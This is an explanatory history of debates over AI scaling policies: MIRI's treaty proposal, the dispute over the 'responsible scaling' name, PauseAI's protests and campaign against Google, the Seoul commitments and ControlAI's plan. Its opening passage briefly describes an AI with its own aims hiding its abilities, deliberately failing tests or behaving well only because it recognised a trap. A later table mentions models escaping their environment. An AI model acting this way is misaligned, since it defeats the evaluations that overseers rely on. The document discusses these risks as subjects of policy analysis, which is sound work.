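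The example proves that a weak test can be badly wrong. It doesn't prove that a thorough one would be, and Barnett and Thiergart accepted that testing could in principle work against misuse. Testers need only be better than criminals at getting dangerous help out of a model, and they can have advantages that criminals lack, such as a version without safety training. (A thief who steals the weights gets most of those advantages too.)

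Their case is more convincing for a model that pursues aims of its own. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester knows how to bring out, or recognise a test and fail it on purpose. Further training can sometimes force a model to show what it can do, but only where people have examples to train it on, and nobody has examples of an attack no human has thought of. Testers can also tempt a model to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. They learn something important if it misbehaves, but if it behaves well, it may have spotted the trap.

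Barnett and Thiergart admitted that they had no adequate alternative. They recommended audits by outsiders with the same access as the developer, better security, and cautious "red lines" that would halt development until the company could make a principled case for safety. Such red lines amount to a stricter scaling policy checked by outsiders, so MIRI's researchers, like Soares, saw some use in the basic mechanism. They also warned that once a test showed danger, a company would feel pressure to find a quick fix or dismiss the result as immature science. Karnofsky later described pressure inside Anthropic to find its models below the thresholds, which suggests that this concern was justified.

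None of this softened MIRI's public position. In December 2024, it called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research (MIRI, 2024).

### The draft treaty

MIRI has since turned most of Soares's list into a draft agreement between the United States and China, which other countries could join. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two governments would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as ControlAI's cap in 2023. They would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, and monitor any run above 10^22. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run. The agreement would restrict research into better chips and more efficient training methods.

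Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, a cluster just small enough to escape this rule would pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks and reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about five years. Sixteen chips ten times as fast could reach the limit in six months, which is one reason for MIRI to want control over chip research as well.

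In answer to Soares's question about the brink, the draft would also let members impose sanctions on any country or group that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on its facilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. In the much smaller first stage that MIRI suggests, the two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips.

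## The dispute over the name "responsible scaling"

Nate Soares rejected both the name of the policies and their contents when he wrote that nobody could scale frontier AI responsibly at present. Two weeks earlier, on 17 October 2023, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had posted on Twitter that "responsible scaling" sounded as if it came from the lobbying firm behind "clean coal". Miotti and Wasil quoted him at the start of their argument against voluntary commitments.

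Tegmark objected to the name "responsible scaling" for the same reason that critics object to "clean coal", the coal industry's term for ways of burning coal with less pollution. Those critics say that the result is still dirty and that the phrase hides this. A reader of Holden Karnofsky's 2023 defence of scaling policies made the objection more precisely, writing that a company with such a policy might be acting more responsibly than one without, but that it does not follow that the company is acting responsibly.

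Tegmark's joke was a little unfair to ARC Evals, which was a nonprofit. The joke also overstates his objection to the policies' contents, since his institute borrowed Anthropic's safety levels two weeks later.

### What officials might hear

Akash Wasil of ControlAI thought the name could do harm. Commenting on Karnofsky's post, he wrote that the name sounded like the product of a propaganda department, and that "at minimum" he hoped RSPs would "get renamed". He also wanted the people who wrote the policies to say plainly that they were not sufficient. He believed the British government was looking for something substantial to show voters before the Bletchley Park summit, and that if companies gave ministers a weak measure with "responsible" in its title, ministers could announce that they had done the responsible thing and move on.

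The British government adopted most of the phrase, as "responsible capability scaling". ControlAI thought "responsible scaling" important enough to use as its campaign's web address, and later counted it as a success that Rishi Sunak had reportedly avoided the phrase. But the critics named no official whom it had misled, and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, did not treat the companies' policies as sufficient.

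Policy analysts also used the phrase without being reassured by it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with the government's guidance. Its *Responsible Scaling* recommends that Anthropic adopt risk thresholds that outsiders can verify and that should probably be lower than its existing ones. The science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe was more hostile in *Figuring on Biggering*. He argued in the week of the summit that nobody could trust "responsible capability scaling" to produce an honest assessment of AI risk. He introduced the subject with a Dr. Seuss verse in which a factory owner explains that he meant no harm but had to keep growing. Stilgoe did not belong to any of the pause groups, so suspicion of the phrase was not limited to them.

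Oliver Habryka took the name apart in a written dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka listed three false ideas that he thought it conveyed:

- The speed of scaling is the main thing that determines whether a developer is acting responsibly.
- It is clearly possible to scale responsibly.
- An AI company should keep scaling by default.

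The third did accurately describe Anthropic's plan, so on that point Habryka was objecting to the policy as much as to its name. He also quoted a similar complaint from James Payor, who liked much of the content but thought the name seemed deliberately chosen to make it harder to coordinate a halt. Neither offered evidence of this intent.

Habryka found the same overconfidence in ARC Evals' definition, under which an RSP "specifies" what level of AI a developer is prepared to handle safely. He pointed out that a company can only state what it believes it can handle, and that it may be wrong. Greenblatt agreed and suggested adding the word "claiming". METR has since edited other parts of the post but has not added that word to the definition.

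### "Catastrophic scaling"

Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the name should reflect the size of the risk. If a policy leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, he argued, "catastrophic scaling" is an accurate name for what it permits. He had asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. Their estimates were several times higher than 1%, and ranged up to 5%.

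For comparison, Campos cited the American standard for nuclear reactors, which limits a design's chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 per year. A yearly risk of 1% is 100 times higher, and core damage is a far smaller disaster than extinction.

The weak point in Campos's argument is the 1% figure. He based it on asking acquaintances and did not report how many. He used it in some places for extinction and in others for catastrophe, which under Anthropic's definition could mean thousands of deaths. Greenblatt, who took the risk of an AI takeover seriously, said he was not very worried about ASL-3 models.

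Events since then do not show whether Campos's acquaintances were right or far too pessimistic, because humanity would probably have survived either way. Anthropic has operated models under its ASL-3 safeguards for about a year and a half. Humanity would have had a 98% chance of surviving that long if the yearly risk of extinction were 1%, and about a 93% chance if it were 5%.

To get a better estimate, Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts. The panel would estimate, for example, how likely Russia or China was to steal an ASL-3 model and what might follow. Anthropic had not published such an estimate when it chose the word "responsible", so that word had no more numerical support than the adjective Campos used.

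### The alternatives

Campos set two requirements for a better name. It should not imply the result of a safety test before anyone has run it, as "scaling" does by suggesting that the developer will go ahead. It should also make clear that the policy is neither sufficient nor a good basis for regulation. He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments", with a warning near the top of each document that its authors did not recommend it as public policy. They would also point readers to a separate list of measures they thought sufficient.

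Others preferred names that kept more of the detail:

| Proposed name | Argument for it | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary Safety Commitments | Shows that nobody enforces the policy | Also covers promises unrelated to scaling, e.g. labelling AI images |
| AGI Scaling Policy (Payor's suggestion) | Drops the claim to be responsible and states what the company is building | Still assumes scaling |
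| Conditional Pause Commitments (Habryka's) | Puts the emphasis on when a company will stop and when it may resume | Leaves out the safeguards that decide whether it must stop |
| Tiered or iterated scaling policy | Describes the mechanism without judging it | Still assumes scaling |

OpenAI had chosen a different name before the summit. In late October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". One LessWrong commenter thought "risk-informed" was more honest than "responsible", though another later worried that it might be just as reassuring. OpenAI published the full document in December as the Preparedness Framework.

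OpenAI gave a technical reason for avoiding Anthropic's term. In its statement for the summit, OpenAI (2023) explained that a model's abilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms, and that it wanted a name that covered all such progress. This is a sound reason for avoiding "scaling", but it doesn't apply to "responsible" or explain why OpenAI abandoned its own first choice of name. After that change, OpenAI updated the name in the statement but left the reason the same.

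The difference was also smaller in practice than the explanation suggests. Anthropic scheduled its tests by effective compute, so its policy already covered improvements that the word "scaling" leaves out.

Critics of the term "responsible scaling" liked OpenAI's alternative, "Preparedness Framework", for reasons OpenAI had not given. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the company had avoided a term that he and many others considered inaccurate. Wasil had complained that Anthropic's wording signalled to policymakers that the situation was "under control". In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (January 2024), he found OpenAI's document clearer and more likely to cause concern than Anthropic's. One commenter hoped the title would lead officials to ask what the company was preparing for. Officials could equally take it to mean that OpenAI was prepared, and the title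 does not indicate that the company might have to stop.

### The case for keeping a specific name

Karnofsky leaned towards agreeing with Wasil that another name would be better, but he didn't feel strongly and doubted that it still mattered once companies were using different terms. Greenblatt accepted that the name was misleading and wondered whether he was underestimating the importance of names, but he cared more about having a written policy that people could criticise.

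This reply assumes that people read the policies. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a May 2024 LessWrong post about companies' promises there, complains that hardly anyone paid attention to their contents. According to the post, people mostly noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not. If that was true, critics of the policies' contents had good reason to care about the name, since it was the part most likely to reach a busy official.

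In the discussion below that post, one participant objected that companies should not describe their own scaling as responsible, because that was for the public and governments to judge. The participant wanted to call the whole class of documents "voluntary safety commitments" and keep each company's own title for its own policy. Another replied that the term was too broad, because it would also cover a promise to spend heavily on safety research by 2026, which would not include a point at which the company had to stop scaling.

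A third commenter listed what made an RSP distinctive. The developer makes commitments about creating models as well as releasing them. It sets red lines in advance, and if it does not yet know how to make models safe beyond one, it does not cross it until it has published a new policy and the public has had time to examine it. It also gives outsiders evidence that it is keeping its commitments.

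The critic answered that no company's policy met this standard, and that all of them let executives decide when the safeguards were good enough. But the critic accepted a further argument, that sceptics also need a specific name because without one they would find it hard to explain why some future policy was better than an RSP. The name did not have to include "responsible", so the commenter who made this argument preferred "tiered" or "iterated" scaling policy.

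The other practical defence was that people already knew the term. After OpenAI published its framework, one LessWrong user suggested renaming the site's "Responsible Scaling Policies" tag. The post's author replied that "RSP" was imperfect but established, and that writers who want to be understood should follow standard usage. A critic countered that the term was standard only in a small circle of AI safety specialists. The critic thought most policymakers had never heard of an RSP but did know what voluntary commitments were.

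### The names that lasted

The LessWrong author who defended standard usage predicted that the terminology would change only if METR or several leading companies tried to change it. Both then moved away from the original term, although the companies did not agree on a replacement. Google DeepMind called its document the Frontier Safety Framework. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), used "frontier safety policy" because companies had different names for the same idea and he wanted one that belonged to none of them. His term meets Campos's first requirement, since it does not assume that scaling will go ahead, but not his second, since it does not signal that the policy may be insufficient.

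Outside the companies, usage stayed mixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* uses "Preparedness Framework" for all such policies, including Anthropic's. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, kept using the old term. Its May 2024 newsletter reported that companies had agreed to "RSPs" in Seoul, under the headline *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*. Its writers evidently had no objection to the name, even though they warned that the policies were not enough.

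It is hard to show that the critics caused any of these changes. OpenAI announced its first alternative nine days after Tegmark's post, so the criticism could have influenced it, but OpenAI may also simply not have wanted to use a competitor's name. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", and in May 2026 it wrote that its approach still drew on METR's proposal. OpenAI did not mention the objections to the name in either acknowledgement, and Painter did not cite them either.

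The critics had clearer success with their request for plain statements. Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to offer. Campos had asked that ARC Evals' post distinguish voluntary commitments from recommended policy. In reply, Karnofsky pointed to edits "in this direction" and accepted that early communications could have emphasised the point more.

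Anthropic still calls its policy the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, although it described the policy as a "voluntary framework" when announcing version 3.0. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry somewhat resemble Campos's proposal that each policy should point to the measures its authors would want from regulation. In 2024, defenders of a specific name treated a commitment to stop as one of the main differences between an RSP and an ordinary voluntary pledge, but Anthropic has since dropped such a commitment.

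## PauseAI's protests at company offices and summits

In 2023 and 2024, PauseAI demonstrated outside AI companies and government buildings to demand that governments stop the training of more powerful models. The protests had very little to do with the companies' own scaling policies. Neither the organisers' published demands nor news coverage of the main events identified a scaling policy as a target. PauseAI's disagreement with such policies appears in its proposal and in the arguments of Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US. The movement did not build a protest around a company's safety promise until 2025.

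### A limit at GPT-4

PauseAI's proposed treaty would ban training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4 without guarantees of safety and democratic control. An international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would enforce it. Developers would need the agency's approval for every release and every training run above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests one billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion, so developers would need approval even for models far below the GPT-4 limit. Inspectors would look for illegal training runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and encouraging whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

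PauseAI's proposal leaves no room for thresholds that a company sets for itself. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a developer with a model as good as GPT-4 could start training a better one, test it along the way and stop if it saw warning signs. Under PauseAI's proposal, the developer could not start training if it expected the new model to beat GPT-4. It could not use good test results to get the ban lifted, because there would be no model to test yet. It would have to guarantee safety in advance, which nobody knew how to do, and also satisfy the condition of democratic control. PauseAI considers a superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control, so a company could not meet that condition through better engineering.

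PauseAI wants a model to be released only if independent testers have checked it for dangerous abilities and found none. Even at that stage, the group warns against relying on tests alone.

PauseAI concluded that the pause had to be global because it doesn't expect any country or company to hold back for long while others continue. It still says that individual countries, above all the United States, can and should act immediately. It also expects training costs to fall until a potentially superintelligent model might be trained for a few thousand dollars, so it suggests that governments consider restricting better chips and the publication of more efficient training methods.

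### The protests of 2023 and 2024

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | Organisers hoped for up to 30 | A global moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 | A summit on AI risk and a pause imposed by governments |
| 29 September 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | 25 | An end to the public release of model weights |
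| 21 October 2023 | Several countries | – | A ban on building superintelligence |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | – | The same ban, and an immediate, indefinite pause |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | "Dozens" | A halt to work on AGI and no military clients |
| 13 May 2024 | Thirteen countries | About 20 in London, about a dozen in San Francisco | A freeze on new frontier models and an international treaty |

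PauseAI's website lists 14 protests in 2023, 11 of them before Anthropic published the first scaling policy. One was at OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 May. PauseAI has described a demonstration in Brussels as its first action, but the list includes protests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind a few days earlier. The London organisers also planned to recruit outside a conference of the effective altruism movement, from which many AI safety researchers came.

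In Brussels, one of the five protesters carried a placard that called a 10 percent risk of extinction unacceptable, according to a press report reposted on the blog Slow Around the Sun (2023). In its press release, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not stop voluntarily because they would fall behind competitors, and that countries had the same reason not to go first. It concluded that governments had to agree on a pause at a summit. PauseAI was therefore arguing against relying on companies to restrain themselves four months before any of them had a scaling policy. The British government announced its AI safety summit on 7 June, but such a small protest is unlikely to have been the reason.

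The protest at Meta came ten days after Anthropic's policy took effect, but it concerned a different issue, Meta's practice of letting anyone download the weights of its Llama 2 model. The organisers explained in their press release, in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), that people with the weights can strip out the safety training and that Meta cannot recall a model after releasing it. Elmore organised the event, which PauseAI lists as "not officially PauseAI". In her call to the protest, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, she also asked Meta to take responsibility for harm its AI caused. Defenders of open models replied that openness was the only way to ensure trust, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*.

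The protesters were closer to Anthropic than to Meta on releasing model weights. Elmore complained that Meta, "unlike other top AI labs", planned to keep releasing them. Anthropic's policy required the company to guard its weights. The protesters called for "responsible release" two and a half weeks before Max Tegmark mocked "responsible scaling" as a lobbyist's phrase.

PauseAI aimed its next two protests at the Bletchley Park summit. PauseAI (2023) announced simultaneous demonstrations in eight countries for 21 October. The invitation, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, gave seven locations in six countries, and Elmore later also spoke of seven protests. PauseAI complained that no draft law anywhere would prevent or even delay superintelligent AI. It blamed lobbying, saying that politicians mostly met AI company executives, who would push for measures in their own interest.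 That description could fit scaling policies, but PauseAI did not mention them.

PauseAI did not mention responsible scaling policies at Bletchley Park either, although ControlAI was campaigning against them in London and the British government had published the companies' policies five days earlier. PauseAI (2023) repeated its October demands word for word. It objected to a remark by Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, that a pause would be "premature", and to a government paper that seemed to assume AGI was many years away. Its demand that regulation apply before training started did conflict with scaling policies. PauseAI wanted this because it is very hard to stop an ability from spreading once a model has it. It asked the companies only to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle.

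In February 2024, PauseAI and a group called No AGI gathered outside OpenAI as employees left work, and urged engineers to quit. The immediate cause was OpenAI's decision the month before to remove a ban on military uses from its usage policy. VentureBeat reported that PauseAI's Elmore would accept AGI if it were safe, while No AGI opposed building it at all. Elmore also criticized self-regulation in general, saying that "self governance is not enough for these companies" and that they needed external regulation. OpenAI had issued its Preparedness Framework only two months earlier, but the protesters' published demands did not mention it. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* mentions the company's preparedness team only as background.

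The protests of 13 May 2024 took place a week before the second AI summit, in Seoul. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported protests in 14 cities and quoted the group's goal of persuading the ministers who would attend the summit. PauseAI (2024) again reused its demands from October. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported that Liron Shapira, a spokesperson at the protest outside OpenAI's office, hoped the summit would establish that companies had no right to decide on their own to release ever more advanced AI. Like Elmore in February, Shapira was objecting to self-regulation in general.

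Some coverage made PauseAI sound more moderate than it was. Its written proposal required a guarantee of safety before training, but TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) reports that the protesters would let development continue if companies first agreed to thorough safety evaluations. By that description, a company with a good scaling policy had already met much of the protesters' demand.

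Elmore had practical reasons for keeping policy details out of protests. She found journalists were much more interested in the Meta protest than in the October one, possibly because a dispute with a company is easier to follow than a demand about what governments should do. She chose OpenAI for the February protest partly for this reason. She also avoided discussing specific measures with the public, because listeners tended to conclude she was advocating whichever compromise she had just described. A protest against scaling policies would have required explaining a document few passers-by had heard of and why a company's promise to stop under certain conditions was not good enough.

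### Why Elmore thought nobody could time a pause

Elmore explained her objection to a more specialised audience in early 2024, in The Inside View's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. In her view, what people now called cutting-edge safety work was just a way of developing AI. A company makes its model more capable, tests it, and hopes that each step is small enough for tests to reveal a danger in time. She objected that this always requires "building stuff that you don't know is safe first".

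She compared the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake just before the edge. The driver has to know where the edge is, and nobody knows which abilities would make a model dangerous. If researchers did know, she argued, they would already have solved much of the safety problem. She was arguing mainly against a "surgical pause", a halt that governments would time for when it would do the most good. The same argument applies to scaling policies, which use tests to decide when to halt.

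Elmore also thought campaigners had to start early because governments are slow. Some people in AI safety organisations had told her to wait for a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that would turn the public against the companies. She feared that such an event might never come, saying "The next warning shot is the shot", and expected that a movement would need organisers in place before it if it did.

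An early pause would also be harder to defeat by cheating. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes a certain amount of computing power, and that better methods cut this amount to a third every year. If the pause starts at one-sixth of the dangerous amount, the margin Anthropic aimed for in its tests, a cheat who repeats the largest legal training run will have a dangerous model in about 20 months. If the pause starts at one-hundredth, it will take just over four years. Elmore thought a pause would also slow investment in chips, which would lengthen the delay.

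The interviewer objected that waiting to pause has benefits, since ChatGPT had made it far easier to persuade politicians of the risk, and researchers might be learning much faster from recent models than they had from those of 2019. Elmore agreed that it would be ideal to learn as much as is safely possible and then stop, but she said this was "not a policy proposal" because nobody could tell when to stop.

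Elmore's cliff comparison proves less than she claimed. A driver who cannot see the edge may still have good evidence that it is not within the next ten metres, and a test with a safety margin is meant to provide that kind of evidence. This works only if the margin is wide enough, a question Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI examined more carefully later that year. Elmore did not know where the danger began either, so her own limit was a guess. Millions of people had used GPT-4 without catastrophe, but nothing showed that the next model would be different. Companies have since gone far beyond GPT-4 without the disaster she feared, so the edge was not just past that point. Nobody has located it yet, and Anthropic's inconclusive tests in 2025 support her view that developers would not see a clear line as they approached it.

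Elmore was more open to compromise than PauseAI's slogans suggest. She had hoped the Bletchley Park summit would cap models at GPT-4's level. Failing that, she would have liked a high ceiling on abilities, under which a model able to run a town by itself, for example, would count as unsafe. She rated this a somewhat better than average outcome. She would also have welcomed hardware licences. Responsible scaling policies set thresholds too, but she was talking about limits that governments would impose.

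Her complaint at OpenAI in February explains why that mattered to her. Even a well-placed threshold is useless if the company can move it, and the organisers argued that nobody could trust a company whose safety limits could be "revised out of convenience". Elmore also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but was back within days after it did so in November. She asked what the point of OpenAI's policies was if they did not stop the company from doing whatever it wanted.

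The military ban governed what customers could do with OpenAI's products. It was not a scaling policy, and removing it did not weaken any commitment to stop training. Elmore's example therefore showed only that OpenAI would change a published rule when its plans changed. Anthropic provided a much closer example in 2026, when it removed the promise to pause from its scaling policy.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro protest and letter

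PauseAI changed its approach in 2025 and began to demand that a company keep a voluntary promise. At the Seoul summit, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include promises to assess models before deployment and to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in testing. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) called this an apparent violation of the company's promises in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

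Google's product head for Gemini said the release was "experimental" and the company had already run safety tests. But TIME reported that Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The first report came out 22 days after the release and contained little about safety. On 28 April, Google added 17 pages on specific tests, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The report now mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

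In a timeline of the affair, PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of the commitment to test before deployment, and of explicitly violating the commitment to explain how governments were involved. The caution in the first charge was sensible, because a late report does not prove that the tests were late, and Google had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The second charge was stronger, because Google had declined to say whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had taken part, even when Fortune asked.

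On 30 June, PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office, having expected more than 100 people. The message was "Stick to your commitments". PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands:

- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
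- It should say, for each model, which government agencies and other outsiders tested it, and when.

PauseAI said a moratorium was still its ultimate goal. It acknowledged that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, although most leading models by then exceeded the limit in its own proposal. It argued that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, nobody could hold them to account later. It also thought enforcing the Seoul commitments would protect the summits' standing and make regulation easier to pass.

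The same three demands appeared in an open letter on 29 August from 60 British parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatures, including those of Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for support. The letter cites estimates that advanced AI has a 10% or greater chance of causing human extinction, but it does not call for a pause, so the signatures are not evidence of support for a moratorium. Leaving out that demand probably helped PauseAI attract politicians from more than ten parties.

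Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the AI Security Institute. The company also gave TIME the names of three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and confirmed that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. These details partly answered the third demand, five months late.

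Some people worried about AI risk criticized the campaign. One argued that a model's public release is the wrong time to ask for a safety report, because most of the danger comes from models that a company uses internally. A supporter answered that the report's delay mattered mainly as a sign that Google had broken its promise to test the model thoroughly before releasing it.

OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, the same delay as Google's, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind was based in London. He said that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and wanted regulation to replace them.

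The protests grew in 2026 and again called for a pause. On 28 February, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco the following month, starting outside Anthropic's headquarters. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported that the organisers wanted companies to commit publicly to pausing if the risks became too great. Anthropic's scaling policy had contained a roughly similar commitment until a month earlier.

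## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the pause groups' alternatives

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to write what amounted to scaling policies. PauseAI later accused Google DeepMind of breaking these commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with Mistral in France, Zhipu in China, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and two organisations in the United Arab Emirates.

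Half a year earlier, ControlAI had campaigned to stop governments from endorsing scaling policies at Bletchley Park. If the campaign prevented an endorsement there, it only delayed one, because these policies were now a voluntary international norm.

### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to publish a "safety framework" on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies would:

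- assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, with specific examples
- explain which safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds
- explain what they would do if a model reached one

Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below a threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise.

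On paper the pledge was in one respect stricter than Anthropic's 2023 policy, which let training continue until a test gave a warning. A Seoul signatory promised to continue only if it had assessed that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. That is closer to the burden of proof that Miotti and Wasil wanted, but each company makes the assessment and chooses the thresholds itself. One company might stop at a model that gives a biology graduate real help with a weapon, while another stops only at a model that can design a new pathogen unaided. The second could then release a model that the first would have to withhold, without either breaking the pledge. The pledge also covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that it had nothing to assess.

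In *The Checklist*, an essay of September 2024, Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman proposed judging such policies by what he called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about the dangers of AGI. The test imagines that a rival adopts a copy of the policy and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy would still make the rival act safely, or at least make it obvious if the rival didn't. Someone who later applied the test to the companies' policies thought nobody knew how to write one that passed without being extremely conservative. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, so Bowman's example was close to a real case. Even Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, had not yet decided which safeguards went with which threshold.

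Governments also made a looser promise. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons.

### Tegmark and Wasil on the pledges

Max Tegmark was unhappy with the direction of the summits. Times News' *Leading scientist warns big tech downplays existential threat AI* (2024) summarises a Guardian interview in which he argued that corporate pressure had diverted attention from AI's capacity to kill people and was slowing regulation. He compared models that can pass for human in conversation to Enrico Fermi's 1942 nuclear reactor, which physicists took as a warning that a bomb was within reach.

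The companies' pledges do not fit this complaint very well, since they dealt with severe risks and included a promise to halt. Tegmark's point about regulation was better supported, because the Seoul summit produced no binding rules. The title of the next meeting, the AI Action Summit, left out the word "safety", which had been in the title of the Bletchley Park summit. The change is consistent with his account of a drift, but it is slight evidence and does not show that companies caused the drift.

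Akash Wasil questioned whether governments should base regulation on the pledges. In an online discussion, another participant had argued that a scaling policy's rule for stopping could still become the foundation of effective regulation. Wasil agreed that it could, but doubted that this was sensible. He accepted that the policies might have been a real improvement when they were new, and that it was useful for OpenAI and Anthropic to acknowledge that their models might soon help people make weapons. But officials had since become more aware of the risks, and he thought that if they started from first principles, they might well ask for more than a legal version of the companies' own policies.

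He thought that the policies assumed that nobody needs to act until tests show danger, that developers will then have time to find the right safeguards, and that development should otherwise continue roughly as planned. An official who had never read a scaling policy might question all three assumptions and consider alternatives, such as a partnership between government and industry.

Wasil preferred to start from a recent paper that Bengio had co-written, apparently *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. According to Dazed, 25 experts had published it the day before the summit. Under its proposals, developers would have to show in advance that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Governments would be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, halt it if necessary, and require security that could withstand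 a hostile state's hackers. Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledges that same week, although he was asking for much more.

Later laws provide some evidence for both sides' views. California and New York have made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, but neither state requires a licence or proof of safety before training.

### *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI published its own plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024, with Miotti as lead author. The plan takes the risk of extinction as given and sets out how to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than humans, for 20 years. Countries would first introduce national bans and licences, then create international institutions to keep rivalry from undermining those rules. Finally, they would develop a science of intelligence so that engineers could predict what an AI system could do before building it.

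In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said he specified 20 years partly to make himself and his co-authors ask whether the measures together would hold for that long, instead of whether each would help a little. He also thought governments would need about that long to build the institutions and the science. *A Narrow Path* estimates that superintelligence could otherwise arrive in three to 15 years, so the ban would last beyond the end of that range.

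Three of the proposed rules concern what a system can do or what its developer knows about it:

| Rule | What it would forbid | What it would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AIs improving AIs | GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5 | Transcribing developers' meetings, or designing chips with AI |
| No breaking out | A model that can escape its environment, if the developer cannot remove or contain that ability | The same model once the developer has done so |
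| No unbounded AI | A general model whose developer cannot show that it will not help with biological weapons | A network trained only to find cancer in scans |

Miotti admitted that Anthropic and OpenAI already used their models to speed up their engineers' work, and he left borderline cases to the courts. The first rule would disrupt far more of the companies' work today than in 2024.

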